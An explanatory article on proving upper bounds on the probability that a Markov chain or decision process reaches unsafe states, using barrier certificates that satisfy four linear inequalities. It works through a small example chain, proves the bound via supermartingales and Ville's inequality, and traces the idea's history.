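# Certifying the safety of a Markov decision process with linear inequalities

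## What question does the certificate answer?

A Markov decision process models a system that moves from state to state in discrete steps, partly at random and partly under the control of a person or program that chooses actions. Dynamic programming is the standard method for computing good choices in such models, and *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) lists robots, autonomous vehicles, drones and water networks among the method's uses. Some states are unsafe, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. The safety question is how likely the system is to enter an unsafe state before its task ends.

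A certificate proves an answer of the form "at most p". It assigns one number to each state, and the numbers must satisfy a short list of linear inequalities. Anyone can check the inequalities with ordinary arithmetic, without knowing or trusting the method that produced the numbers.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov chain is the simpler case without actions. It consists of a set of states and, for each pair of states x and y, a transition probability P(x, y), which is the chance that a system now in x will be in y one step later. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Given the present state, the earlier history of a run adds no information about where it goes next. This is called the Markov property. A modeller who thinks that history matters can still include the relevant part of it in the state, such as how much fuel is left or how many attempts have failed, but this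 makes the set of states larger.

A Markov decision process adds a set of actions, and the transition probabilities now depend on the action u as well: P(x, u, y). A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, with π(x, u) for the probability of picking u in x. Fixing the policy turns the decision process back into a plain Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

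P_π(x, y) = Σ_u π(x, u) · P(x, u, y)

Suppose that in some state a slow action never leads to a collision and a fast action leads to one with probability 0.2. If a policy chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, the resulting Markov chain moves from that state to a collision with probability 0.1. The chain includes only this combined probability, not the actions or the coin flip, so checking whether any fixed policy is safe means analyzing the chain it produces.

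The policies in this formula are stationary, meaning that they depend on the current state but not on the time, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu consider no others. For finite models, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that stationary policies without randomness suffice if the only aim is to minimize or maximize the probability of reaching some set. The restriction can be severe when a policy must both reach a goal and respect a safety bound. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that the probability of reaching the goal can then be higher under time-dependent policies than under stationary ones by a margin arbitrarily close to one.

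### Which risk counts

The safety question needs three sets of states. The unsafe set U holds the states to avoid. The exit set E holds the states where the task is over and the risk stops counting; it has no state in common with U. The guaranteed set A holds the states for which somebody wants to claim the bound p, usually the possible starting states. (The word "target" is best avoided here. Wisniewski and Bujorianu use it for the exit set, while Chatterjee and colleagues use it for the set whose probability of being reached they compute, which in a safety problem is U.)

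The hitting time of a set is the first step, counting from 0, at which the chain is in that set. If the chain never gets there, the hitting time is infinite, a convention that Cameron (2022), in *Markov Chains*, spells out. With T_U and T_E for the hitting times of U and E, the safety function s is

s(x) = the probability, starting from x, that T_U < T_E.

So s equals 1 on U and 0 on E. A run that never enters either set has two infinite hitting times, so the strict inequality fails and the run counts as safe. By this definition, a robot that wanders a corridor forever is safe, and anyone who also wants it to arrive has to require that separately.

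Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*, call a state x p-safe if s(x) ≤ p. Their abstract uses "less than p", but their formal definition allows equality, so p can be the smallest bound that holds. For a set A, they take the largest value of s on A, so a claim about A concerns its worst starting state, not the average. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safety of stochastic systems*, pose the same problem for Markov processes in general, where the probability of reaching a forbidden set before leaving the "working" state space should be below p.

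### A chain small enough to solve by hand

Bujorianu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small chain that can also illustrate most of the theory. State 3 is unsafe and state 4 is the exit, so U = {3} and E = {4}. The guaranteed set is A = {1, 2}.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 (unsafe) | to 4 (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

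The last row has no influence on s, since a run that has arrived in state 3 has already failed.

To compute s, look one step ahead. After one step from state 2 the chain is in some new state, and by the Markov property the risk from then on is just the value of s at that new state. So s(2) is the average of s over the possible next states:

s(2) = 0.4·s(2) + 0.1·1 + 0.5·0

The 1 is there because state 3 is unsafe and the 0 because state 4 is the exit. Moving the s(2) terms to one side gives 0.6·s(2) = 0.1, hence s(2) = 1/6. The same step from state 1 gives

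s(1) = 0.3·s(1) + 0.4·s(2) + 0.3·0

and so 0.7·s(1) = 0.4/6, hence s(1) = 2/21, or about 0.095.

To check these values, we can ignore the steps on which the chain stays put, since they only cause delay. When the chain leaves state 2, it goes to state 3 rather than the exit with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. When it leaves state 1, it goes to state 2 with probability 0.4/0.7 = 4/7, so it reaches state 3 from state 1 with probability 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21. The set A is therefore p-safe for p = 1/6 and for no smaller p, while state 1 alone would be p-safe for p = 0.1.

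The result in this example depends heavily on the choice of exit set. In the original chain, state 4 leads back to state 3 with probability 0.4 and on to a fifth state with probability 0.6. Bujorianu and colleagues print transition probabilities for the fifth state that only keep the chain there or return it to state 4. With those probabilities, a run that is never stopped eventually enters state 3 with probability 1 from every starting state. The figure of 1/6 is correct for a job that ends on arrival in state 4, but it would badly mislead someone whose system keeps running.

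The equations here have exactly one solution because the chain is certain to leave states 1 and 2 eventually. A safe state that leads only to itself would add the equation s(x) = s(x), which every number satisfies, even though the true risk from that state is 0. Cameron proves that in such cases the hitting probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution.

### Averages one step ahead

The computation above averaged s over next states. The certificate needs the same average for other functions, and it has a short notation. For any function h on the states, Ph is the function whose value at x is the expected value of h one step after x:

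(Ph)(x) = Σ_y P(x, y) · h(y)

For a concrete number, take h(1) = 0.1, h(2) = 0.2, h(3) = 1 and h(4) = 0 in the running example. From state 1 the average is

(Ph)(1) = 0.3·0.1 + 0.4·0.2 + 0.3·0 = 0.11.

This h equals 0.1 in state 1 and rises to 0.11 on average after one step. In the same notation, the exact probability s satisfies Ps = s at every state outside U and E.

### Why not simply simulate?

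In the running example, we can estimate s(1) without writing down an equation by simulating the chain many times from state 1 and taking the fraction of runs that enter state 3 before state 4. This method works well for this chain. According to *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), estimating a probability q with relative error δ takes about 1/(qδ²) runs, which is roughly a thousand for q = 2/21 and an error of 10 percent.

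The trouble starts when failures are rare, which is exactly when a safety claim is worth having. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same formula asks for a hundred million runs. Somebody who makes do with a thousand will most likely see no failure at all and report an estimate of zero. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that there is no way around this for plain simulation: the number of runs has to grow at least in proportion to 1/q, and if it grows more slowly, the estimate almost surely misses any fixed relative accuracy. (Cleverer sampling schemes, which steer the runs towards failures, can do much better.)

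Even a simulation with enough samples gives a different kind of guarantee from a proof. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes sample-based guarantees as having two layers of probability: a claim about how accurate the prediction is, and a level of confidence that the random samples were good enough to make that claim valid. "The risk is at most 0.17, with 99 percent confidence" leaves a 1 percent chance that the procedure gave an invalid bound, in addition to the risk itself. Sampling also requires a distribution to sample from. In *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, Loureiro and Cunis (2026) object that when a system's starting state is uncertain, the results depend heavily on the distribution the analyst assumes for it, often a normal distribution, and the true one may differ.

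Simulation needs only a system we can run, while this kind of certificate needs the transition probabilities, and its conclusion is only as reliable as those probabilities. When both methods are available, they serve different purposes. A simulation result far above a supposedly proven bound is strong evidence of a mistake in the model or the proof.

Unlike the small chain, a large model needs a program to solve its equations. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the program's answer may be wrong because of ordinary bugs, algorithms whose unsoundness nobody has noticed, rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, or faults in outside libraries such as commercial solvers. They therefore have the program output a certificate along with its answer, so that a much simpler checker can confirm the answer. They proved their own checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. While they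 were still building the tool, checking the certificates helped them find and fix bugs in the code that computed the certificates.

### The four inequalities

For the bound p on the set A, the certificate is a function h on the states, with h = 0 on the exit set E, that satisfies

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
2. (Ph)(x) ≤ h(x) at every state x outside E;
3. h(x) ≥ 1 at every state x in U;
4. h(x) ≤ p at every state x in A.

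Bujorianu and colleagues state the problem in terms of a function h. Roughly, h is a danger score that is never negative, does not rise on average as the chain runs, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and starts at p or less. If such an h exists, every state in A is p-safe. All four conditions are linear in the unknown values h(x) and in p, so a standard linear-programming solver can search for h and the smallest workable p at the same time.

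The functions h and s are easy to confuse, partly because of the vocabulary. Bujorianu and colleagues, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu, use "safety function" for s, the exact probability. They use "barrier function" or "barrier certificate" for h, the function in the inequalities, which only has to lie on or above s. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction between the safety probability, which dynamic programming computes, and a barrier function, which is a non-negative function that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and yields a bound. The exact s satisfies the inequalities, with p equal to its largest value on A, but so do many other functions, and a certificate is useful because it need not be exact.

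The running example has several certificates. Bujorianu and colleagues offer h = (0.1, 0.2, 1) for states 1, 2 and 3, the function used in the calculation of Ph above. It violates the second inequality because the average of h one step after state 1 is 0.11, more than h(1) = 0.1. (Their final figure of 1/6 is still right, since it agrees with the exact solution.) Raising h(1) to 0.12 fixes this. The average is then 0.116 at state 1, against a value of 0.12, 0.18 at state 2, against 0.2, and 0.5 at state 3, against 1. So (0.12, 0.2, 1) is a valid certificate, and it proves that A is 0.2-safe, a weaker claim than the true 1/6.

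Values very close to s can fail the inequalities. Rounding s down to (0.095, 0.166, 1) breaks the second inequality at state 2, where the average, 0.1664, exceeds 0.166. Rounding up to (0.096, 0.167, 1) satisfies all the inequalities and proves the bound 0.167. Rounding up does not always work, because a higher value at one state also raises the averages at the states that lead to it. This is why h(2) = 0.2 was too high for h(1) = 0.1. Chatterjee and colleagues found that floating-point rounding usually makes certificates invalid in this way, so their checker uses exact fractions.

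## What does each inequality require?

Only one of the four inequalities, Ph ≤ h, involves the transition probabilities. The other three restrict the values of h on particular sets of states and are the same for any chain with the same U and A. Anything a certificate proves about the chain's behaviour therefore depends on Ph ≤ h. Without it, we could set h = 1 on the unsafe states and h = 0 everywhere else. That function is non-negative, is at least 1 on U and is 0 on A, so it would certify zero risk for every chain, regardless of its transition probabilities. In the running example, it is (0, 0, 1) for states 1, 2 and 3, and Ph ≤ h rules it out at state 2, where the value is 0 but the average one step later is 0.1.

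### Ph ≤ h, worked backwards from the unsafe state

To repair (0, 0, 1), we have to raise h(2) until the average no longer exceeds it, and then do the same for h(1). Written out, the condition is

state 2: 0.4·h(2) + 0.1·h(3) ≤ h(2), which means h(2) ≥ h(3)/6

state 1: 0.3·h(1) + 0.4·h(2) ≤ h(1), which means h(1) ≥ (4/7)·h(2)

At state 3 the inequality is 0.5·h(3) ≤ h(3), which holds for any non-negative value. The inequalities at states 1 and 2, together with h(3) ≥ 1, describe every certificate for this chain. If h(3) = 1 at the unsafe state, then h(2) must be at least 1/6, and h(1) must be at least 4/7 of h(2).

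Checking by hand is this easy because the chain can stay in a state but never returns to one it has left. If state 2 could lead back to state 1, h(1) and h(2) would each appear in the other's inequality, and we would have to find values that satisfy both at once.

The two lines also show that h(1) must be at least 0.8/7, or about 0.114, when h(2) = 0.2, so the value 0.1 in the certificate (0.1, 0.2, 1) that Bujorianu and colleagues print is too low. They also give the wrong bound for this certificate. Their general bound is the largest value of h on A divided by the smallest value of h on U, which here is 0.2/1 = 0.2, but they write 1/6, the exact value. Only an h with h(2) = 1/6 and h(3) = 1, or a multiple of it, would give 1/6.

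The printed value for state 1 is still a true bound, since 2/21 is below 0.1. If an inequality is violated, h does not prove the bound, but the bound may be correct.

### h ≥ 1 on U

If we drop h ≥ 1 on the unsafe states, h = 0 satisfies every remaining inequality with p = 0, again in every chain.

The condition h ≥ 1 on U sets the scale of h. If h satisfies h ≥ 0 and Ph ≤ h, then so do 10·h and h/10, so we can't interpret a value like h(1) = 0.12 until we know how large h is on U. The general bound of Bujorianu and colleagues is therefore a ratio. For example, h = (0.24, 0.4, 2) gives 0.4/2 = 0.2, the same bound as h = (0.12, 0.2, 1). Requiring h ≥ 1 on U makes the division unnecessary and puts h on the same scale as the risk, which is exactly 1 in an unsafe state.

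The function h must be at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose a drone's unsafe states are collisions and dead batteries, but h is at least 1 only at collisions. Then h can be close to 0 at a dead battery, and the resulting bound covers only collisions.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, combine h ≥ 0 and h ≥ 1 on U into the single requirement that h lie on or above the function that is 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. This is neat, but the two parts fail in quite different ways, as the discussion of h ≥ 0 below shows.

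### h ≤ p on A

Without h ≤ p on A, the function that is 1 at every state outside the exit set always satisfies the remaining inequalities. Its average one step later is the probability of not exiting on that step, which cannot exceed 1. This function is a valid certificate, but it proves only that the risk is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

The three inequalities other than h ≤ p already make h(x) an upper bound on the risk from every state x. Requiring h ≤ p on A gives a single bound for the states of interest, and the smallest p that works is the largest value of h on A. The same h can therefore prove different bounds for different choices of A. For example, h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) proves a bound of 0.2 for A = {1, 2} and 0.12 for A = {1}. If A contains an unsafe state, h must be at least 1 and at most p there, so p cannot be below 1.

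Bujorianu and colleagues require h ≤ p on A, the states for which they claim safety. A summary that calls these the "target states" would be ambiguous, because Bujorianu and colleagues use "target set" to mean U when they set up the linear equations for s, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu use "target" to mean the goal, that is, the exit set.

Suppose such a reader imposes h ≤ p at the goal instead of on A. If failures after reaching the goal don't count, h is 0 there and the condition always holds. In the running example, h(4) = 0, so the condition holds even with p = 0, although a run from state 2 fails with probability 1/6. If the process continues after the goal and Ph ≤ h holds there too, the condition bounds only the risk that remains after arrival. For a delivery robot, it would bound the chance of a collision after the robot drops off the parcel, but not during the trip.

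On neither reading do the inequalities show that the system reaches its goal, since a run that never ends counts as safe. If state 1 led only to itself, for instance, h(1) = 0 would pass. (A proof of arrival needs a lower bound on a probability, so its inequalities point the other way, as Chen and colleagues note.)

### h ≥ 0

Non-negativity is redundant in the running example, because the two lines above together with h(3) ≥ 1 force every value to be positive. The standard example of why it matters is a symmetric random walk on the integers, which moves one step left or right with probability 1/2 each. Let U = {1}, and let the walk start at 0 with no exit set. Take h(x) = x.

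The average of x − 1 and x + 1 is x, so Ph = h everywhere. Also, h(1) = 1 and h(0) = 0. Every condition except h ≥ 0 therefore holds with p = 0, yet this walk is known to reach 1 with probability 1.

The problem shows up if we stop the walk when it reaches 1 and average h over all runs after many steps. The average is still exactly 0, even though nearly all runs have failed by reaching 1. The failed runs together contribute almost 1 to the average, but the few that remain are so far to the left, on average, that their negative values cancel this contribution.

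Requiring h ≥ 0 again rules this out. For the walk, Ph ≤ h means that h(x) − h(x−1) ≥ h(x+1) − h(x) at a state x. If h(1) exceeded h(0) by some d > 0, then each further step to the left would lower h by at least d, and h would eventually become negative. So h(0) ≥ h(1) ≥ 1, and a certificate can prove only the bound p = 1, which is the true value.

The failure can also occur with finitely many states. Let state a lead to an unsafe state with probability 1/2, and otherwise to a harmless state z that leads only to itself. Set h(z) = −1, h(a) = 0 and h = 1 at the unsafe state. The average of h one step after a is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0, so Ph ≤ h holds at a, and it also holds at z. The supposed bound on the risk from a is h(a) = 0, but the true risk is 1/2.

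For a finite chain, this problem arises only if the chain has a state like z, from which it cannot reach U or E. If it can reach U or E from every state, h ≥ 0 follows from the other conditions and h = 0 on E. Suppose h had a negative minimum at some state x. Since Ph ≤ h, the average of h over the next states would be at most this minimum, so h would equal the minimum at each of them. Repeating the argument shows that h would equal the minimum at every state reachable from x. But at least one of those states is in U or E, where h is not negative, which is a contradiction.

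A function with negative values is not always worthless. If h never falls below −c, we can add c and divide by 1 + c, then set the values on E back to 0. The result satisfies all four inequalities, and the bound changes from p to

(p + c)/(1 + c).

In the example with state z, where c = 1 and p = 0, this gives 1/2, the exact risk. For the random walk, no c is large enough. But if we add an exit at −N, the function (x + N)/(1 + N) is a certificate, and it shows that the risk starting from 0 is at most N/(N + 1). This bound is the exact probability of reaching 1 before −N, and it tends to 1 as we move the exit further away.

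In infinite state spaces, requiring h ≥ 0 also helps ensure that expected values exist, since an average over infinitely many positive and negative values may not. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) studies systems in which an adversary also influences the next state. It uses the non-negativity of h, together with a weak form of continuity, to ensure that the worst-case expected value exists.

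### Where Ph ≤ h has to hold

Papers differ on whether Ph ≤ h must hold at the unsafe states. Bujorianu and colleagues require it at every state outside the exit set, including those in U. Chen and colleagues and *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* require their versions of the condition only at safe states.

The two requirements differ. Suppose an unsafe state with h = 1 leads to a second unsafe state with h = 5. Then Ph = 5 at the first state, which violates Ph ≤ h. Intuitively, this shouldn't matter, since the run has already failed and h can take any value afterwards.

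This doesn't matter, because we can cap h at 1. Suppose that h satisfies Ph ≤ h only outside U and E, and let g = min(h, 1).

- Outside U and E, g ≤ h gives Pg ≤ Ph ≤ h, and g ≤ 1 gives Pg ≤ 1, so Pg ≤ min(h, 1) = g.
- On U, h ≥ 1 gives g = 1, and so Pg ≤ 1 = g.

The capped function is still non-negative, still at least 1 on U and no larger than h on A. Any bound that we can prove with the weaker requirement, we can therefore also prove with the stronger one. (Chen and colleagues do find that existing certificates can be needlessly loose because of how they treat unsafe states. But their complaint concerns claims about a fixed number of steps, for which the condition has extra parameters.)

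The exit set is another matter, and here the exemption is essential. Without a stop at state 4, the original chain is certain to enter state 3 eventually. The inequalities reproduce this if we let h(4) take any value and impose Ph ≤ h there and at state 5, which returns to state 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put:

state 5: h(5) ≥ 0.2·h(4) + 0.8·h(5), which means h(5) ≥ h(4)

state 4: h(4) ≥ 0.4·h(3) + 0.6·h(5) ≥ 0.4·h(3) + 0.6·h(4), which means h(4) ≥ h(3) ≥ 1

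Working back through states 2 and 1 gives h(2) ≥ 1 and h(1) ≥ 1, so the inequalities correctly no longer give the bound of 1/6. Setting h = 0 on E and exempting E from Ph ≤ h implements the choice not to count risk after the exit. Bujorianu and colleagues do the same by deleting the exit states from the transition matrix. The rows of the smaller matrix can then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall in each row is the probability of exiting on the next step.

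### Why the system is linear

Once we have fixed the chain and the three sets, the transition probabilities are known numbers, so Ph at a state is a weighted sum of the unknown values of h. Every condition then compares sums of that kind with each other or with a constant. If p is unknown too, h(x) ≤ p becomes h(x) − p ≤ 0, which is linear in h and p together. For the running example, the whole problem is to minimize p subject to

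0.7·h(1) − 0.4·h(2) ≥ 0

0.6·h(2) − 0.1·h(3) ≥ 0

h(3) ≥ 1

h(1) − p ≤ 0

h(2) − p ≤ 0

with all values non-negative. The minimum is p = 1/6, with h(2) = 1/6 and h(3) = 1. The value h(1) can be anything from 2/21 to 1/6, because p depends only on the worst state in A. A user who wants a sharp value at both starting states can minimize h(1) + h(2) instead.

Linearity would be lost if two unknowns were multiplied together or if one were divided by another. The ratio in the general bound of Bujorianu and colleagues is not linear in h, which is another reason to fix the scale with h ≥ 1. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, work with certificates of arrival whose one-step condition multiplies the expected next value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. For a fixed factor that condition is linear. A search for the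 function and the factor at the same time contains their product, and an ordinary linear-programming solver cannot handle it. (They also treat an alternative formulation without the factor, which they consider more convenient for computation.)

Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate, with a bound no worse than the same average of their bounds. The state-by-state minimum of two certificates is a certificate too. The proof is the argument for capping at 1, with the second certificate in place of the constant.

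We can combine partial results by taking their minimum at each state. In the running example, the function (0.17, 0.17, 1) satisfies the inequalities and gives a tighter bound than (0.12, 0.2, 1) at state 2, but a looser one at state 1. The minimum of the two, (0.12, 0.17, 1), has an average one step later of 0.104 from state 1 and 0.168 from state 2. Neither average exceeds the function's value at that state, so the minimum also satisfies the inequalities. It proves that A is 0.17-safe and keeps the bound of 0.12 for state 1.

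## Why does any function that satisfies the inequalities bound the risk?

We must prove that h(x) ≥ s(x) at every state x. Since h ≤ p on A, this gives s ≤ p on A. The inequality Ph ≤ h concerns a single step, while s(x) concerns runs of any length, so we connect the two by tracking the average of h over all possible runs.

### The average of h never rises

The bound s(x) ≤ h(x) holds if x is in U, because s(x) = 1 ≤ h(x), and if x is in E, because both are 0. For any other x, suppose the chain starts at x and each run stays in the first state of U or E that it reaches. Let M_n be the value of h at the run's state after n steps. Then M_0 = h(x), and the later values are random.

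Suppose we have watched a run up to step n. If it has already stopped, M_{n+1} = M_n. If it has not, it is at some state y outside U and E. By the Markov property, the expected value of M_{n+1} is then (Ph)(y), which is at most h(y) = M_n. In both cases

E[M_{n+1} | the run up to step n] ≤ M_n.

A random sequence with this property is a supermartingale. (If the two sides are always equal, it is a martingale. Confusingly, a supermartingale is the one that tends to go down.) Averaging over all runs gives E[M_{n+1}] ≤ E[M_n], and repeating this back to step 0 gives

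E[M_n] ≤ h(x) for every n.

We stop runs when they enter U so that the average of h at later steps still counts them as failures. In the running example, half of the runs that enter the unsafe state 3 would otherwise move to state 4 one step later, where h is 0, and would add nothing to the average at that step.

### From the average to the risk

After n steps, some runs have stopped in U, some have stopped in E and some are still going. Since h ≥ 0, leaving out the last two groups can only lower the average. (This is the only step that uses h ≥ 0.) In the runs that remain, M_n is at least 1, because h ≥ 1 on U. So

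h(x) ≥ E[M_n] ≥ the probability of having stopped in U by step n.

As n grows, the probability on the right increases towards s(x), the probability of ever stopping in U. The probability on the right is at most h(x) for every n, so its limit is too, and h(x) ≥ s(x).

Nothing here requires the runs to stop. Take a random walk on the integers that moves right with probability 1/3 and left with probability 2/3, starting from 0, with U = {3} and no exit. The function h(x) = 2^(x−3) is positive, equals 1 at 3 and satisfies

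(Ph)(x) = (1/3)·2^(x−2) + (2/3)·2^(x−4) = 2^(x−3) = h(x).

The risk from 0 is therefore at most h(0) = 1/8. This bound is exact. The average of M_n is 1/8 for every n, and the runs that never reach 3 drift left, where h tends to 0, so in the limit only the failures contribute to the average. Seven runs in eight never stop and so have no final value of h, which is why the proof uses a fixed n and takes the limit only at the end.

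### The running example, step by step

In this example, the certificate is h = (0.12, 0.2, 1) for states 1, 2 and 3, with h(4) = 0, and every run starts in state 1. The table shows where the runs are after n steps.

| n | In state 1 | In state 2 | Stopped in 3 (unsafe) | Stopped in 4 (exit) | Average of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1200 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1160 |
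| 2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.1068 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.757 | 0.1008 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0312 | 0.0898 | 0.8765 | 0.0963 |
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 | 0.0952 | 0.9044 | 0.0953 |

After two steps, for instance, the average is

0.09·0.12 + 0.28·0.2 + 0.04·1 + 0.59·0 = 0.1068.

Leaving out the runs still in states 1 and 2 reduces this to 0.04, the probability of having failed by then. As n grows, the probability of failure rises and the average falls, and both tend to 2/21, or about 0.095.

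The certificate's bound of 0.12 is too high by about 0.025. Each visit to state 1 lowers the average by 0.12 − 0.116 = 0.004, and each visit to state 2 lowers it by 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02. Bujorianu and colleagues calculate that the chain, starting from state 1, makes on average about 1.43 visits to state 1 and 0.95 to state 2. The total expected decrease is therefore 1.43·0.004 + 0.95·0.02 ≈ 0.025, which accounts for the excess.

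The function (0.1, 0.2, 1) that Bujorianu and colleagues print violates Ph ≤ h at state 1, but the same calculation works if we replace that inequality with one over four steps. From state 1, the function's average rises from 0.1 to 0.11 after one step, then falls to 0.105 after two, 0.1003 after three and 0.0976 after four. From state 2, it falls from 0.2 to about 0.168 over four steps. So if we look at the stopped chain only at every fourth step, the average never rises. We miss no failures, because a run that has stopped in state 3 is still there at the next look, and the rest of the proof still holds. The function therefore proves that the risk from state 1 is at most 0.1. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) develop similar certificates in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. A k-inductive certificate has to satisfy the supermartingale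 condition only over k steps at a time, with a looser condition in between.

### Ville's inequality

The proof used very little about Markov chains once we had the sequence M_n. What mattered was that M_n is a supermartingale and never negative. For any such sequence and any level c > 0,

P(M_n ≥ c for some n) ≤ E[M_0]/c.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) credits to Jean Ville in 1939. The proof in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, has the same steps as the one above, except that it stops each run when M_n first reaches c instead of when the chain enters U. Setting c = 1 gives the safety bound, because a run that enters U before E has M_n ≥ 1 on entry, and the probability that M_n ever reaches 1 is at most M_0 = h(x).

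Under the more familiar Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number with mean m is at least c with probability at most m/c. Applied to M_n, it covers only one fixed step n. If we didn't stop the runs, we would have to apply it at every step and add up the bounds. In the running example, ten steps would give 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. Ville's inequality covers every step at once with the same bound that Markov's inequality gives for one.

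It also bounds the probability that h reaches a given level below 1. In the running example, when the chain starts in state 1, h reaches 0.2 with probability at most 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. The true probability is that of reaching state 2, which is 4/7, or about 0.57. If a system's h starts at 0.001, an alarm set at h = 0.1 will go off in at most 1 percent of runs, provided that the model is right.

### A gambler who cannot borrow

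Ville thought about these sequences in terms of betting. A gambler starts with an amount p, less than 1, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and never stakes more than he has. The probability that he ever reaches 1 is then at most p. If he started with 0.2 and could reach 1 with probability 0.3, he could stop there and hold at least 0.3 on average, but fair or unfavourable games cannot raise his average above 0.2.

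He can reach this limit. If he starts with 1/8 and goes double or nothing on three fair bets, he ends up with 1 if he wins all three, which has probability 1/8.

He could also try the old casino system of doubling the bet after every loss. According to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009), the word "martingale" meant this system for centuries. Suppose he has 7/8 and wants to win another 1/8. He bets 1/8, then 1/4 if he loses, then 1/2 if he loses again. Only three losses in a row ruin him, so he succeeds with probability 7/8, which equals the amount he started with. With unlimited credit, he could keep doubling until he won, which would be certain to happen eventually, but the condition h ≥ 0 rules out that credit.

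In a certificate, h is the gambler's capital. He holds h(y) at state y and bets on the chain's next transition. Afterwards he holds (Ph)(y) on average, which is at most h(y). He starts with at most p, and whenever the chain fails by entering U, he has at least 1. No such betting system can reach 1 from at most p with probability greater than p, so the chain fails with probability at most p.

### The ratio bound

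The ratio bound of Bujorianu and colleagues comes from choosing a different level c, namely the smallest value of h on U. Write H_U for this value, which must be positive, and H_A for the largest value of h on A. A run that enters U before E reaches the level H_U, so Ville's inequality gives s(x) ≤ h(x)/H_U, and for the worst starting state in A

risk ≤ H_A / H_U.

In *Safety of stochastic systems*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove the same bound for processes in continuous time, where the argument needs more care, including a continuous h. They start from a more general inequality, which also allows negative values:

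c · P(M_n ≥ c at some point up to time b) ≤ E[M_0] + E[the debt at time b],

where the debt is the amount by which M_b is below zero, if it is. This gives a number for what goes wrong without h ≥ 0. In the earlier example with h = −1 at a harmless state, the starting value is 0, but the average debt is 1/2, which is exactly the risk that the false bound missed. When h ≥ 0 there is never any debt, and the extra term disappears.

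Wisniewski and Bujorianu's example is a particle in Brownian motion (continuous random motion without a preferred direction) on a disk of radius 10. The unsafe set U is the disk of radius 1 around the center, the task ends when the particle leaves the large disk, and A consists of the points at distance 5 or more from the center. They take h = 100 − r², where r is the distance from the center. The average of h falls over time, and h is at most 75 on A and at least 99 on U, so the risk is at most 75/99, or about 0.76.

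That bound is valid but loose. The standard formula for Brownian motion in the plane gives a risk of ln(10/r)/ln 10 from distance r, which is about 0.30 at r = 5. The ratio bound with h = ln(10/r) gives exactly this value, since H_A is then ln 2 and H_U is ln 10. Both functions satisfy the inequalities, but the earlier one gives a bound two and a half times as large. The proof shows that any certificate gives a valid bound, but not how to choose one that gives a tight bound.

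### Where the argument comes from

Ville wanted to know what makes a single infinite sequence of coin tosses random. Richard von Mises had proposed that in a random sequence, the frequency of heads must converge to a limit, and that this limit must stay the same if we keep only some of the tosses, chosen by a rule that depends only on earlier results. This means a gambler can't gain an advantage by skipping some of the tosses.

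In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (Ville, 2009), a translation of an account he wrote in 1955, Ville recalls finding a gap in this definition. For any countable list of selection rules, there are sequences that pass every test on the list even though their frequency of heads approaches its limit from one side only. With real coin tosses, such a one-sided approach has probability zero.

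To fix this, Ville let the gambler vary the stakes as well. In a note of 1936, translated in *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives* (Ville, 2005), the gambler starts with one unit of capital and in each round risks a proportion of it that depends on the results so far. A sequence counts as random with respect to this strategy if the capital stays bounded. This requirement is sensible because, by Ville's inequality, the capital reaches c with probability at most 1/c, so it grows without limit with probability zero.

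Ville added a way to prove that an event has probability zero, by describing a betting strategy that makes the gambler infinitely rich whenever the event happens. A certificate works the same way, except that the gambler's capital only has to grow from p to 1, and the conclusion is that the event has probability at most p.

Few people took this up at first. Bienvenu and colleagues report that von Mises admitted he didn't understand Ville's theory, and that the probabilist Paul Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition of a martingale. But the American mathematician Joseph Doob saw the theory's value. He reviewed Ville's book, *Etude Critique de la Notion de Collectif*, when it came out in 1939, and later wrote that Ville was the first to study martingales systematically and to show how widely they apply.

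Doob developed martingales into a general theory. A central result, the optional stopping theorem, gives conditions under which the average value of a supermartingale stopped at a random time is no higher than its starting value. The inequality E[M_n] ≤ h(x) above is a simple case, which we could prove directly because the step n is fixed.

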